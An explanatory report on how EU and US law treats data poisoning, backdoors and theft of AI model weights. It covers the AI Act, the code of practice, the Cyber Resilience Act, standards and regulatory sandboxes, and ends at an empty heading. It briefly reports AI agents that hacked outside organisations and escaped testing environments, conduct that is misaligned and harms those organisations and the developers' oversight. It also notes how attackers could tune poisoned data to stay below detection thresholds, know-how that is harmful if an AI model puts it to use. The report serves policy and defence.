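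As of early December 2026, no developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights from its systems. The campaigns that US agencies attribute to Chinese companies involved distillation, not copied weight files. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. In July, the Californian broadcaster KQED reported that no rule in force requires developers to disclose publicly that an AI system has escaped their control, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. Many national-security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

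## 2024 to 2026: cybersecurity duties that cover poisoning and weight theft

RAND's security levels and NIST's guidance on poisoning are voluntary. Binding duties come mainly from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, and from state laws in California and New York. A legal duty may require a result, such as a system that withstands attack, or only a process, such as publishing a security plan. A company can follow a required process and still sell a model with a backdoor. A legal duty may also require a company to test its defences and keep the evidence.

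### High-risk systems under Article 15

The AI Act's most explicit rule on poisoning is in Article 15, which covers high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control, and others because they are safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A business that only uses the system has other duties.

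According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 requires a high-risk system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Model poisoning here means manipulating pre-trained components used in training, which differs slightly from NIST's definition. It therefore covers a downloaded base model with a backdoor, however the attacker planted it.

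Weight theft fits this paragraph less well. Copying a file doesn't alter the system's use, outputs or performance, so theft can only come under "confidentiality attacks", a term the Act does not define. Model extraction probably falls under that term too, since NIST classifies it as a privacy attack.

The Act also separates attacks from accidents, which machine-learning researchers often study together. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that robustness research deals with unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not an adversary caused them. Article 15 covers errors and faults in paragraph 4 and deliberate attacks in paragraph 5. A batch of wrongly labelled training images could come under either paragraph, depending on whether somebody mislabelled them on purpose. Detection tools usually can't determine intent, so a provider that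 finds such a batch should treat it as a possible attack until it knows more.

Article 15(5) requires a result but doesn't fix its level. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the technical solutions only have to suit the risks and circumstances. The rules on accuracy are more concrete, since a provider must state its system's accuracy in the instructions for use and the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. No comparable rules exist for poisoning, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic system can look up how accurate it is, but not what share of deliberately poisoned data the provider's checks would catch.

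The provider must keep technical documentation, which under Annex IV of the Act includes the system's cybersecurity measures, the testing procedures and signed test reports. The annex lets the provider choose the security tests. For most of the listed uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to see the reports unless an authority asks for them.

A 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives providers that build on somebody else's model a stronger claim to the supplier's help. The provider of a high-risk system and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The amendment also made breaches of this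 duty punishable by fines. A provider could use the agreement to obtain the model's weights for a scan, or the supplier's records of where its fine-tuning data came from. The Act does not specifically guarantee access to either, so the provider has to negotiate for it.

### The new dates for high-risk systems

Article 15 is not yet binding. It was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

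Systems already on the market have longer to comply. If a company sells the first unit of a recruitment system in November 2027, it can go on selling the same type and model in 2029 without meeting Article 15, unless the design changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change. This matters a great deal for poisoning, because each new batch of data gives an attacker another opportunity. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

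Under the amendment, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, need not duplicate them.

### The most capable models under Article 55

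General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety and security assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

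Article 55(1)(d), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55*, requires providers of these models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty specifies only this result and doesn't mention poisoning, theft or any test.

The Act's introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but impose no duties, are more specific. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists model theft, accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and unauthorised access among the dangers providers should consider, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Weight theft is therefore clearly within the purpose of Article 55, but has to be read into Article 15. Poisoning is clearly covered by Article 15 and has to be read into Article 55, since the recital mentions data sets only as something to secure.

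### The code of practice and its attacker

On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that shows one way of meeting these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence practice outside Europe. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on such a code until a harmonised standard exists, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. But the 2026 amendment confirms that following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, so a company that has signed it can still be in breach of Article 55.

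In the security commitment of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal has to include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The code defines the non-state outsiders by their resources:

- about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
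- several months of work on the operation, with a budget of up to €1 million
- major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the target

This attacker closely resembles the outside attackers in RAND's SL3. The definition gives testers a standard to test against. Ten people working for four months put in about 170 person-weeks. Two testers hired for two weeks put in four, about 2% of that, so their failure to reach the weights would be little evidence that the company meets its goal.

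Under the code, a signatory has to plan for the hardest case, an attack by a state's intelligence service, only if it judges that service to be an "expected" attacker given what the model can do. The SL5 Task Force assumes a state operation with a hundred times as many people and about a thousand times the budget, so this judgement largely determines how much security the company needs.

The code then lists measures. For weights that the company has not released, it should:

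- keep a register of every device and location where copies are stored
- raise an alert when anyone copies them to an unmanaged device
- encrypt them in storage and in transit
- check at least every six months who and what has access
- harden the interfaces that can reach them, for example by limiting the rate of output

The code's one measure against poisoning is "checking training data for indications of tampering". It doesn't specify which method to use, how much data to check or how much poison the check should catch. A company could meet the wording with a simple keyword search. The requirements for weights are more demanding because weights are a known set of files whose location a company can track.

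A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but it must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The report must also explain how the defences meet the Security Goal. The code calls for frequent red-teaming, periodic tests of staff integrity, and regular outside security reviews if the company lacks the expertise itself. It doesn't specify how often "frequent" or "regular" means, and most of these testing duties apply only "as appropriate".

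The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But it also removes the measure on checking training data, which is part of the same commitment. That makes less sense, because a poisoned model harms its users however good the free alternatives are. Another part of the code gives filtering training data as an example of a safety measure, but this only partly makes up for the exemption. Article 55 itself has no such exemption.

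Signatories also agree to report serious incidents. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must submit its first report within five days of learning of that involvement. The definition of weight exfiltration includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as well as their transfer, so a company shouldn't wait for proof that the weights were transferred. It must also report incidents it only suspects, if the suspicion is reasonably likely. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of its resolution.

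### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce it for the first year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's requests for information, access to models and recalls were to begin on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported the start of enforcement that day. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

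The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office further powers over certain AI systems, mainly those built by the same company that developed the underlying model. The AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, order the company to explain its system and give access to it, and require the company to keep data. It can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate, of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. An order to keep data could help after a suspected poisoning, because investigators need the original training set to trace the cause. But the AI Office can't use these powers to enforce Article 15 before that article applies.

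The Act's first enforcement test came in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

There are good arguments for and against applying the Act to an accident with an unreleased model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, which suggests that such an accident falls outside the law. However, the same provision does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers is certainly operating outside the laboratory. Recital 115 also refers to protecting a model throughout its lifecycle, "if appropriate". The code goes further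 by including AI models among the possible insider threats and calling for signatories to isolate them in technical sandboxes.

Whether the Act covers models before their release will also matter for weight theft. A developer's most valuable weights are often those of its next model, and most of the code's protections for weights concern unreleased models. If the Act does not cover these models, the Commission would have a much weaker legal basis for acting when somebody steals their weights, even if the developer had signed the code.

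Enforcement also depends on staff who can assess technical evidence. When the code appeared, its lead drafters called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. A year later, in its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission promised to strengthen Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they enter the market. It also plans a secure testing platform for organisations in sectors such as energy, health and finance. The plan imposes no new testing duty on developers.

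### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general security law for software and connected devices. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers. It overlaps with the AI Act when a product is also a high-risk AI system, such as recruitment software that a company installs on its own servers.

To avoid duplicate work, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats such a product as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities both meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements. The manufacturer must also show in the EU declaration of conformity that the product achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires. The 2026 amendment repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing its effect.

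The third condition prevents a manufacturer from complying through conventional security alone. Encrypted storage and prompt software updates don't protect against a backdoor that was already in the training data. The essential requirements don't mention poisoning, but a recital says the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider it. The manufacturer must also carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. This is a clearer testing duty than anything in Article 15, although, like Article 15, it doesn't specify which tests to use.

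Several things remain uncovered:

- Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply separately.
- Some products, including medical devices and cars, are outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they have security rules of their own.
- A service that customers use only through a website is usually outside it as well, unless it forms part of a product.
- Meeting it does not satisfy Article 55, so the developer of a leading model can't use this route for its weights.

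The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to the listed uses. The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A backdoor that someone is using would probably count as an exploited vulnerability. Theft of weights from the manufacturer's own servers is less certain to qualify, because the incident has to affect the security of the product. The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware, so it does not have to report attacks it has not detected.

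### Technical standards

A harmonised standard could make Article 15 much more precise. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. An authority can still challenge the provider, but has to explain why following the standard was not enough.

The planned cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is a draft, so following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity. The Commission asked the two bodies for organisational and technical solutions against attacks such as data poisoning, in words close to those of Article 15, but did not name a test or set a detection rate. The drafters could therefore write a standard made up largely of procedures, and a provider could follow it without learning how much poisoned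 data its checks miss.

ETSI, a third European standards body, has finished a standard, announcing the full European version, EN 304 223, in January 2026 after first issuing it as a technical specification, TS 104 223. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was written partly as the basis for an ETSI standard. Under the UK code, developers and operators should include data poisoning when they work out how somebody might attack their system, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). They should also check external components and their suppliers, and developers should keep an audit trail.

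EN 304 223 follows the UK code in requiring developers to test models and systems for security before release, but it prescribes no particular test for poisoning and sets no pass mark. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives scenarios and examples of practical solutions for the UK code, but these are not exhaustive. EN 304 223 also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission's request for AI Act standards went to CEN and CENELEC. A provider can still use it as a checklist, or a buyer can make it binding by contract.

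### California, New York and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

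SB 53 imposes a duty of process and disclosure. It does not set a required level of security, so a developer with weak security could comply by describing it honestly and doing what it described. Publication still puts pressure on developers, because customers, investors and journalists can compare the frameworks. The state can also seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer may use one document for both SB 53 and the EU's code. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework that marks which parts come from each.

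California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Stealing a model and using it for profit would not meet that part of the definition. Under the EU's code, the same theft could require a report within five days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, as SB 53 does. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than SB 53's, and penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million. Neither law expressly requires developers to check training data for poisoning. "Unauthorised modification" of weights would cover an intruder who edits the file, but the phrase fits poorly when a model has learned bad behaviour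 from a poisoned web page.

As of late 2026, no general federal statute requires developers to protect weights or test for poisoning. The House bill on model theft would not set security duties for the companies that own the models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department brought the weights of the most advanced closed models under export controls, but it announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Trade-secret law gives owners an indirect incentive to protect weights, because it lets them sue a thief only if they took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A court would examine those measures only after the theft.

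In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal any state law, so developers still have to comply with those laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

| Rule | Result required | Process required | Evidence of testing | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Resilience suited to the risk | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate | Test reports on file; provider chooses the tests | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
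| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | "Adequate" protection | None specified | None specified | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Stop the attackers named in the Security Goal | Listed measures or equivalents; incident reports | Red-teaming and outside reviews, as appropriate | Voluntary |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Product security suited to the risk | Vulnerability handling and reporting | Regular security tests | Reporting since September 2026; the rest from December 2027 |
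| ETSI EN 304 223 | No measured level | Threat analysis, asset protection, records | Security tests before release | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | No set level for weights | Publish a framework and follow it | None for weight security | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No set level for weights | Publish a framework and follow it | None for weight security | From January 2027 |

### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

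The best reason for flexible wording is that detectors go out of date quickly. If legislators had tried to name a good backdoor test when the AI Act passed in 2024, they might well have chosen a method such as Neural Cleanse, which was not designed for language models. Microsoft's scanner for language models appeared two years later. Amending an EU regulation takes far longer than inventing a new trigger. Attackers would also know which defence to beat if the law named a test, and adaptive attacks have already defeated several detectors.

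Companies also differ in how much data they train on. A small firm that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 of its own documents can have somebody read them all, which is impossible for a developer that trains on trillions of words. A single rule would probably be too strict for the small firm or too lax for the large developer.

The complaint is that a provider can't find out in advance what it has to do. The Act does not define "appropriate" or "adequate". The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but this hardly helps a provider decide whether a filter is good enough. If one provider checks its fine-tuning data with a word-frequency filter and another runs a full trial with planted poison, both have taken measures to detect poisoning, though the filter misses most covert poison. Until an authority or a court rules on such a case, neither provider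 knows whether the filter was enough.

The European Parliament and Council accepted part of this criticism in the 2026 amendment. They acknowledged that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and said that timely guidance would reduce the risk of uneven application between countries. They delayed the duties until more guidance is available, but left them as open-ended as before.

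The complaint is more convincing about evidence than about methods. The law could let providers choose their tests and still require them to report which attacks they tried, how many planted items they used, and the detection and false positive rates. Article 15 already works this way for accuracy, since the provider chooses the metric but must declare the result. Publishing the figures for poisoning might show attackers where a defence is weak, but a provider could give the figures to the authority in confidence.

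## 2026: the EU rules for AI regulatory sandboxes and what an authority can ask

Before its product goes on sale, a company can work through with an authority which poisoning tests Article 15 requires, a question that no finished standard or court ruling answers. Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act create AI regulatory sandboxes for this purpose. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, which the Commission adopted on 10 November 2026, adds common rules for all sandboxes.

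The regulation's recitals, which Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces, describe sandboxes as a way to give companies more legal certainty and authorities a better understanding of AI's risks. An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), sets out the procedure in ten articles. The Commission changed parts of the text before adopting it, so rules in the draft may differ from the adopted ones.

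Each EU country must have at least one national sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, either its own or one it shares with other countries. The European Parliament and Council postponed this deadline from 2 August 2026. Countries can also open regional or single-sector sandboxes.

In some other fields, authorities can temporarily exempt sandbox participants from legal requirements. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) describes the common principles that EU governments agreed on for such schemes in December 2026. An AI regulatory sandbox protects participants from some fines, but they must still meet the AI Act's requirements.

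### Who can take part

Any provider or prospective provider of an AI system within the Act's scope, including public bodies, can apply. Under the draft, the system must not be on the market yet, unless the provider is about to modify it substantially. Providers can apply together with customers or other partners. A company without an office in the EU must pay a fee and appoint a representative who is liable for its participation.

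Small and medium-sized companies with an office in the EU have priority. Larger companies may have to pay the authority's actual costs, but small and medium-sized companies take part free of charge unless their project causes exceptional costs. Under the draft, a cost is exceptional if it exceeds what the authority could reasonably expect from the sandbox plan. A start-up that wants an expensive security test, such as retraining a model on deliberately poisoned data, therefore has a good reason to include it in the plan from the start.

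For cars, aircraft and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery, Articles 57 to 59 apply only once the separate laws on those products include the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### From application to sandbox plan

Suppose a start-up downloads a language model and fine-tunes it to rank job applications, which is a high-risk use. The start-up doesn't know how thoroughly it has to check the model and its fine-tuning data for poisoning.

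The draft lists five selection criteria: the need for a sandbox, the lessons for other companies, the public benefit, the proposal's maturity and economic viability, and how innovative the system is. Uncertainty about what counts as an "appropriate" poisoning test falls under need. According to the recitals on Europalov, the lack of a testing environment is also a relevant difficulty, and a system can be innovative because of "novel measures aimed to ensure compliance". A start-up with an ordinary ranking system but a new method of detecting poisoned data could therefore have a good application.

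The authority must tell the applicant its decision within three months, and the applicant can appeal against a refusal. If the start-up applies on 2 August 2027, the deadline for opening national sandboxes, it may not get an answer until early November. Article 15 applies to recruitment systems from 2 December, so the start-up could have only a month in the sandbox before then. It can stay longer, but to start selling in December, it must meet Article 15 even if the project hasn't finished. Makers of AI for regulated products have until August 2028, so the sandboxes may be more useful to them.

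After admission, the provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan describes the system, the project's aims and activities, and the legal requirements it covers. It sets an end date, states whether the project involves personal data, and contains any necessary safeguards and procedures for serious incidents. If the start-up wants to test its system on real applicants, the plan must include those tests.

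### Provisions that could support a security test

Articles 57 to 59 don't mention data poisoning or weight theft, and neither do the adopted regulation's recitals or the draft's articles. An authority that wants to test for them has to use more general provisions.

Article 58(2)(i) comes closest to addressing security testing directly. It requires the Commission's rules to help develop tools for testing and comparing qualities of AI systems such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 57(6), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, is broader. It requires authorities to provide guidance, supervision and support on identifying risks, testing, protective measures and how well those measures work.

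| Provision | What it covers | How an authority could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(6) | Risks, testing and the effectiveness of protective measures | Ask what share of planted poison the provider's checks find |
| Article 58(2)(i) | Tools for testing robustness and cybersecurity | Develop a backdoor test that several participants can use |
| Draft, Article 4(1) | Records, and requests for further information | Ask for scan results and logs of access to the weights |
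| Draft, Article 5(2)(c) | The project's aims and activities | List a staged attempt to copy a dummy weight file |
| Draft, Article 5(2)(d) | The legal requirements within the project's scope | Include Article 15(5), which names data poisoning |
| Draft, Article 5(2)(f) | Safeguards, and procedures for serious incidents | Require encryption, access limits and reports of suspected theft |

Once the plan lists Article 15(5) among the requirements it covers, a test for poisoned data clearly belongs in the project. A test for weight theft is harder to justify under Article 15, which covers such theft only if it counts as a "confidentiality attack". The authority therefore has a better argument if it treats protection of the weights as a safeguard for the project itself.

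But a standard reporting clause might not cover theft. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The theft of a recruitment model would rarely cause any of these straight away. If the authority wants to know about suspected theft, the plan should expressly require the start-up to report it.

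### The limits of agreement

The authority can propose these tests but can't impose them through the plan, because Article 57(5) requires the provider's agreement. It has some bargaining power because it can refuse to agree to a plan without a poisoning test, and the start-up then loses the authority's guidance, the exit documents and the protection from fines. But joining a sandbox is voluntary, so a company that expects to fail a test can develop its product outside one.

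Under the draft, updates to the plan also need both sides' agreement. If researchers publish a new attack four months into a project, the authority can't add it to the tests without the start-up's consent. A plan can avoid this problem by requiring tests against attacks known on the date of the test, including those published after the project began.

Authorities also have less freedom over paperwork than the draft would have given them. Under the draft, they were to take account of templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states. Under the adopted recitals, they should apply the templates and adjust them only where strictly necessary. An authority should still be able to write a poisoning test into the part of a template that describes the project's activities, but if the Board included such a test in the template itself, authorities in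 all member states would have to consider it.

### Personal data in poisoning tests

A poisoning test often needs real data. Testers can invent the poisoned items, but they need ordinary items like those the system will learn from to measure a realistic false positive rate. For a hospital, those may be patient records it collected for treatment.

Article 59 allows sandbox participants to reuse lawfully collected personal data to develop, train and test AI systems that serve a substantial public interest in an area such as health, the environment, transport or public services. A private tool for ranking job applications probably wouldn't qualify. Participants can use the data only if they need it to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15, and anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't be enough.

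The data must stay in a separate, isolated and protected environment under the participant's control, and only authorised people may access it. The participant keeps logs of the processing for as long as it takes part, and can't use the processing to make decisions about the people in the data. It must delete the data when its participation ends or the retention period expires. It must keep a detailed description of the training and testing, together with the results, in its technical documentation. A hospital that tests for poisoning under Article 59 would therefore have a record that an authority could examine later.

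### Supervision and suspension

While the project runs, the authority keeps its ordinary powers to supervise the company and order corrections. Article 57(11) also requires adequate measures against any significant risk found to health, safety or fundamental rights. If no effective measure is possible, the authority can suspend the tests or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office.

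Suppose a scan shows that the start-up's model always ranks an application first if it contains a certain phrase. Other applicants would lose jobs unfairly, which is a plausible risk to fundamental rights. The start-up could discard the model, fine-tune a clean copy and run the scan again. If it has no clean copy and can't remove the backdoor, the authority has good reason to suspend the project.

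Weight theft fits these grounds less well, because it harms the start-up's business but doesn't necessarily endanger applicants. The draft also lets the authority suspend a project when the participant breaches the conditions in the plan. If the plan requires encrypted weights and a log of everyone who opens them, the authority can suspend the project over a missing log before anyone has shown that the weights were stolen.

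The office that supervises the sandbox may not be the one that checks the product later. North Rhine-Westphalia wants to be the first German state with its own AI sandbox, and its draft law separates supervision of the sandbox from later market surveillance and also divides responsibility for data protection. Botta (2026), in *Gerangel im Sandkasten*, criticises this plan and expects disputes between the authorities and more legal uncertainty. In security testing, one office might accept a scanner as sufficient and another might reject it a year later. The Commission's draft would reduce this risk slightly by requiring the sandbox authority to give market surveillance authorities further information on request.

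### Written proof and exit report

A company can leave the sandbox with two documents, a written proof and an exit report. The authority issues the written proof at the company's request, listing the activities the company successfully carried out. The exit report also covers the results and what the participants learned. Under the draft, the company should receive the report within two months of the end of the project.

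The recitals on Europalov expressly rule out a presumption of conformity based on either document, and the start-up must still complete its own conformity assessment before it sells the system. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess certain products) must take the documents "positively into account" to speed up their own work to a reasonable extent, but they can still decide that the system fails Article 15.

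The start-up therefore gains evidence whose value depends on how detailed the documents are. Under the draft, the written proof would name the types of activity and the legal requirements that the authority evaluated. "Scan for backdoors" could meet that description without stating which scanner the start-up used, what it found or how often it raises false alarms. The draft would require the exit report to describe the main legal questions, any tools and benchmarks worth reusing, and serious incidents, but it contains no rule on detection rates. A company that wants these figures in the report should agree on them in the plan.

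The authority can publish the full exit report only if the company agrees, but under the draft it can publish important non-confidential findings without asking. The draft's default is that the authority can disclose information unless the plan marks it as confidential. If a start-up forgets to mark its detection thresholds, they might appear in a public summary, and an attacker could use them to design poisoned data that stays just below the alarm level. Publishing only the kind of test a company ran is much safer and would still help other companies.

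### What the protection from fines covers

Under Article 57(12), authorities may not impose administrative fines on a participant for breaching the AI Act if it follows the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to another law if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on how to comply. If the start-up breaks data protection law during a poisoning test, for example, it is protected from fines only if the data protection authority did both.

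The protection does less than it appears to, because most duties for high-risk systems begin when a provider puts the system on the market, and a system in a sandbox usually hasn't reached that stage. It matters most when a company tries its system on real people or when another law already applies to the project. The wording is also inconsistent, because the protection mentions only "prospective providers", while the sentence about liability also covers existing providers. A company that already sells an earlier version should ask the authority to confirm its position in writing.

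Participants remain liable for damage that their experiments cause to other people. If the start-up tests its system on real applicants and someone is denied a job because of a backdoor, that person can sue under the usual liability rules, even if the authority approved the test and the start-up followed every instruction. Contracts also remain in force, so a company that loses a licensed model's weights during a test may have to compensate the owner.

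### How much of a frontier model a sandbox can reach

The sandboxes are for AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system. If a start-up uses a commercial model through an API, it can show the authority its prompts, its own data and the model's answers. The weights stay on the servers of the model's developer, which isn't a party to the sandbox plan, so the authority could ask for a behavioural test of the finished system but not for an inspection of the weights or a staged attempt to steal them.

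If the start-up downloads a model, it has the weights and can scan them for backdoors. It has little reason to protect them from theft if anyone can download the same file, but it may want to protect the changes it made in fine-tuning.

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so national authorities couldn't close this gap by using those rules to demand the weights from the developer. The developer could cooperate voluntarily, and under the draft it could join the application as a partner. But a company that spent hundreds of millions on a model has little reason to open its servers for one customer's recruitment system.

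Under Article 57(3a), added by the 2026 amendment, the AI Office may set up its own sandbox for the AI systems it supervises directly. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. They also include AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. In the first case, the applicant or a sister company controls the weights, so the AI Office could propose a scan of the model itself, a review of who can open the weight files and a staged attempt to copy a dummy file in one project.

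It would also draw on knowledge that the national sandboxes lack. The AI Office already supervises the most capable models under Article 55, so its staff could compare a participant's tests with the security measures other developers report. The European Parliament and Council want the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the amendment doesn't set a number.

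This sandbox may be of limited use, for several reasons. The AI Office may open it but doesn't have to. The law gives priority to small companies and small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category), while the developers of the most capable models are mostly very large. A developer that offers only a model would have no system to enter. It is also unclear whether the protection from fines in Article 57(12) would cover a breach of Article 55. The provision refers to breaches of the whole regulation, but Article 57 concerns systems and Article 55 concerns models. A developer's lawyers would probably want this settled before agreeing to a test that might expose weak protection of the weights.

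### Sandboxes under the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 33 of the Cyber Resilience Act provides for separate sandboxes for innovative products that contain software or connect to a network. The authorities that check such products on the market supervise these sandboxes. A company can use one for a limited time to develop and test its product's security before selling it. Every member state needs an AI sandbox, but a Cyber Resilience Act sandbox is optional. Article 33 also has no protection from fines like the one in the AI Act.

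This type of sandbox may be more suitable for testing some forms of weight theft. For example, a camera that recognises faces offline has to store its model's weights on the device, where any buyer can try to extract them. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to protect the confidentiality of stored data, so a test of whether a buyer can extract the weights fits its purpose well. An AI sandbox is better for tests on the training data, because the AI Act addresses poisoning in Article 15, while the Cyber Resilience Act mentions it only in a recital.

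Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets the manufacturer of a product that is also a high-risk AI system join an AI regulatory sandbox. The version of Article 57 of the AI Act on the website of the compliance company Prighter requires member states to ensure that the authorities in charge of different sandboxes cooperate. This could spare a manufacturer from repeating the same test, but neither law requires one authority to accept another's results.

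### The security of the sandbox itself

Ciarravano and Seferi distinguish the security of a sandbox itself from the security testing done through it. An authority could run excellent backdoor scans but store the participants' models on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them.

A sandbox becomes a more attractive target as it collects material from more companies. If an authority stores weights, training data and test reports from ten participants in one place, a single break-in could expose all ten. The test reports may be as useful to an attacker as the weights, since they show which kinds of poisoning each company's checks missed. Participants therefore need to know how well the authority protects this material before they hand it over. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to respect confidentiality, and the draft would require them to keep their records securely,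 but neither rule specifies which attackers their defences should stop.

The simplest precaution is for the authority not to hold the weights. It can watch the tests on the company's servers, or send a test program there and receive only the results. The company could then cheat by testing a cleaner model than the one it intends to sell. To make this harder, the authority can record a hash of the weight file during the test and compare it with the hash of the released version. The hash will also change if an honest company retrains its model, but the authority will then know that the test results are for an earlier version.

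Small companies may lack suitable computers for such tests. The adopted recitals encourage authorities to offer testing facilities or refer participants to existing ones, such as the EU-backed AI Factories, which provide computing power for AI development. This would let more companies afford demanding tests, but it would also create another copy of the weights and give more people access to them. The plan should state where every copy is and who will delete it when the project ends. The conditions that Article 59 sets for personal data (isolation, limited access, logs and deletion) would work equally well for weights, although the Act doesn't require them for weights.

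Shared data can also be poisoned. If an authority gives ten participants the same tampered dataset, the same backdoor could end up in ten products. The authority should therefore check data before distributing it and publish hashes so that participants can detect later changes. To protect itself, it should open participants' model files only on an isolated machine.

### Spain's pilot and a scheme in Singapore

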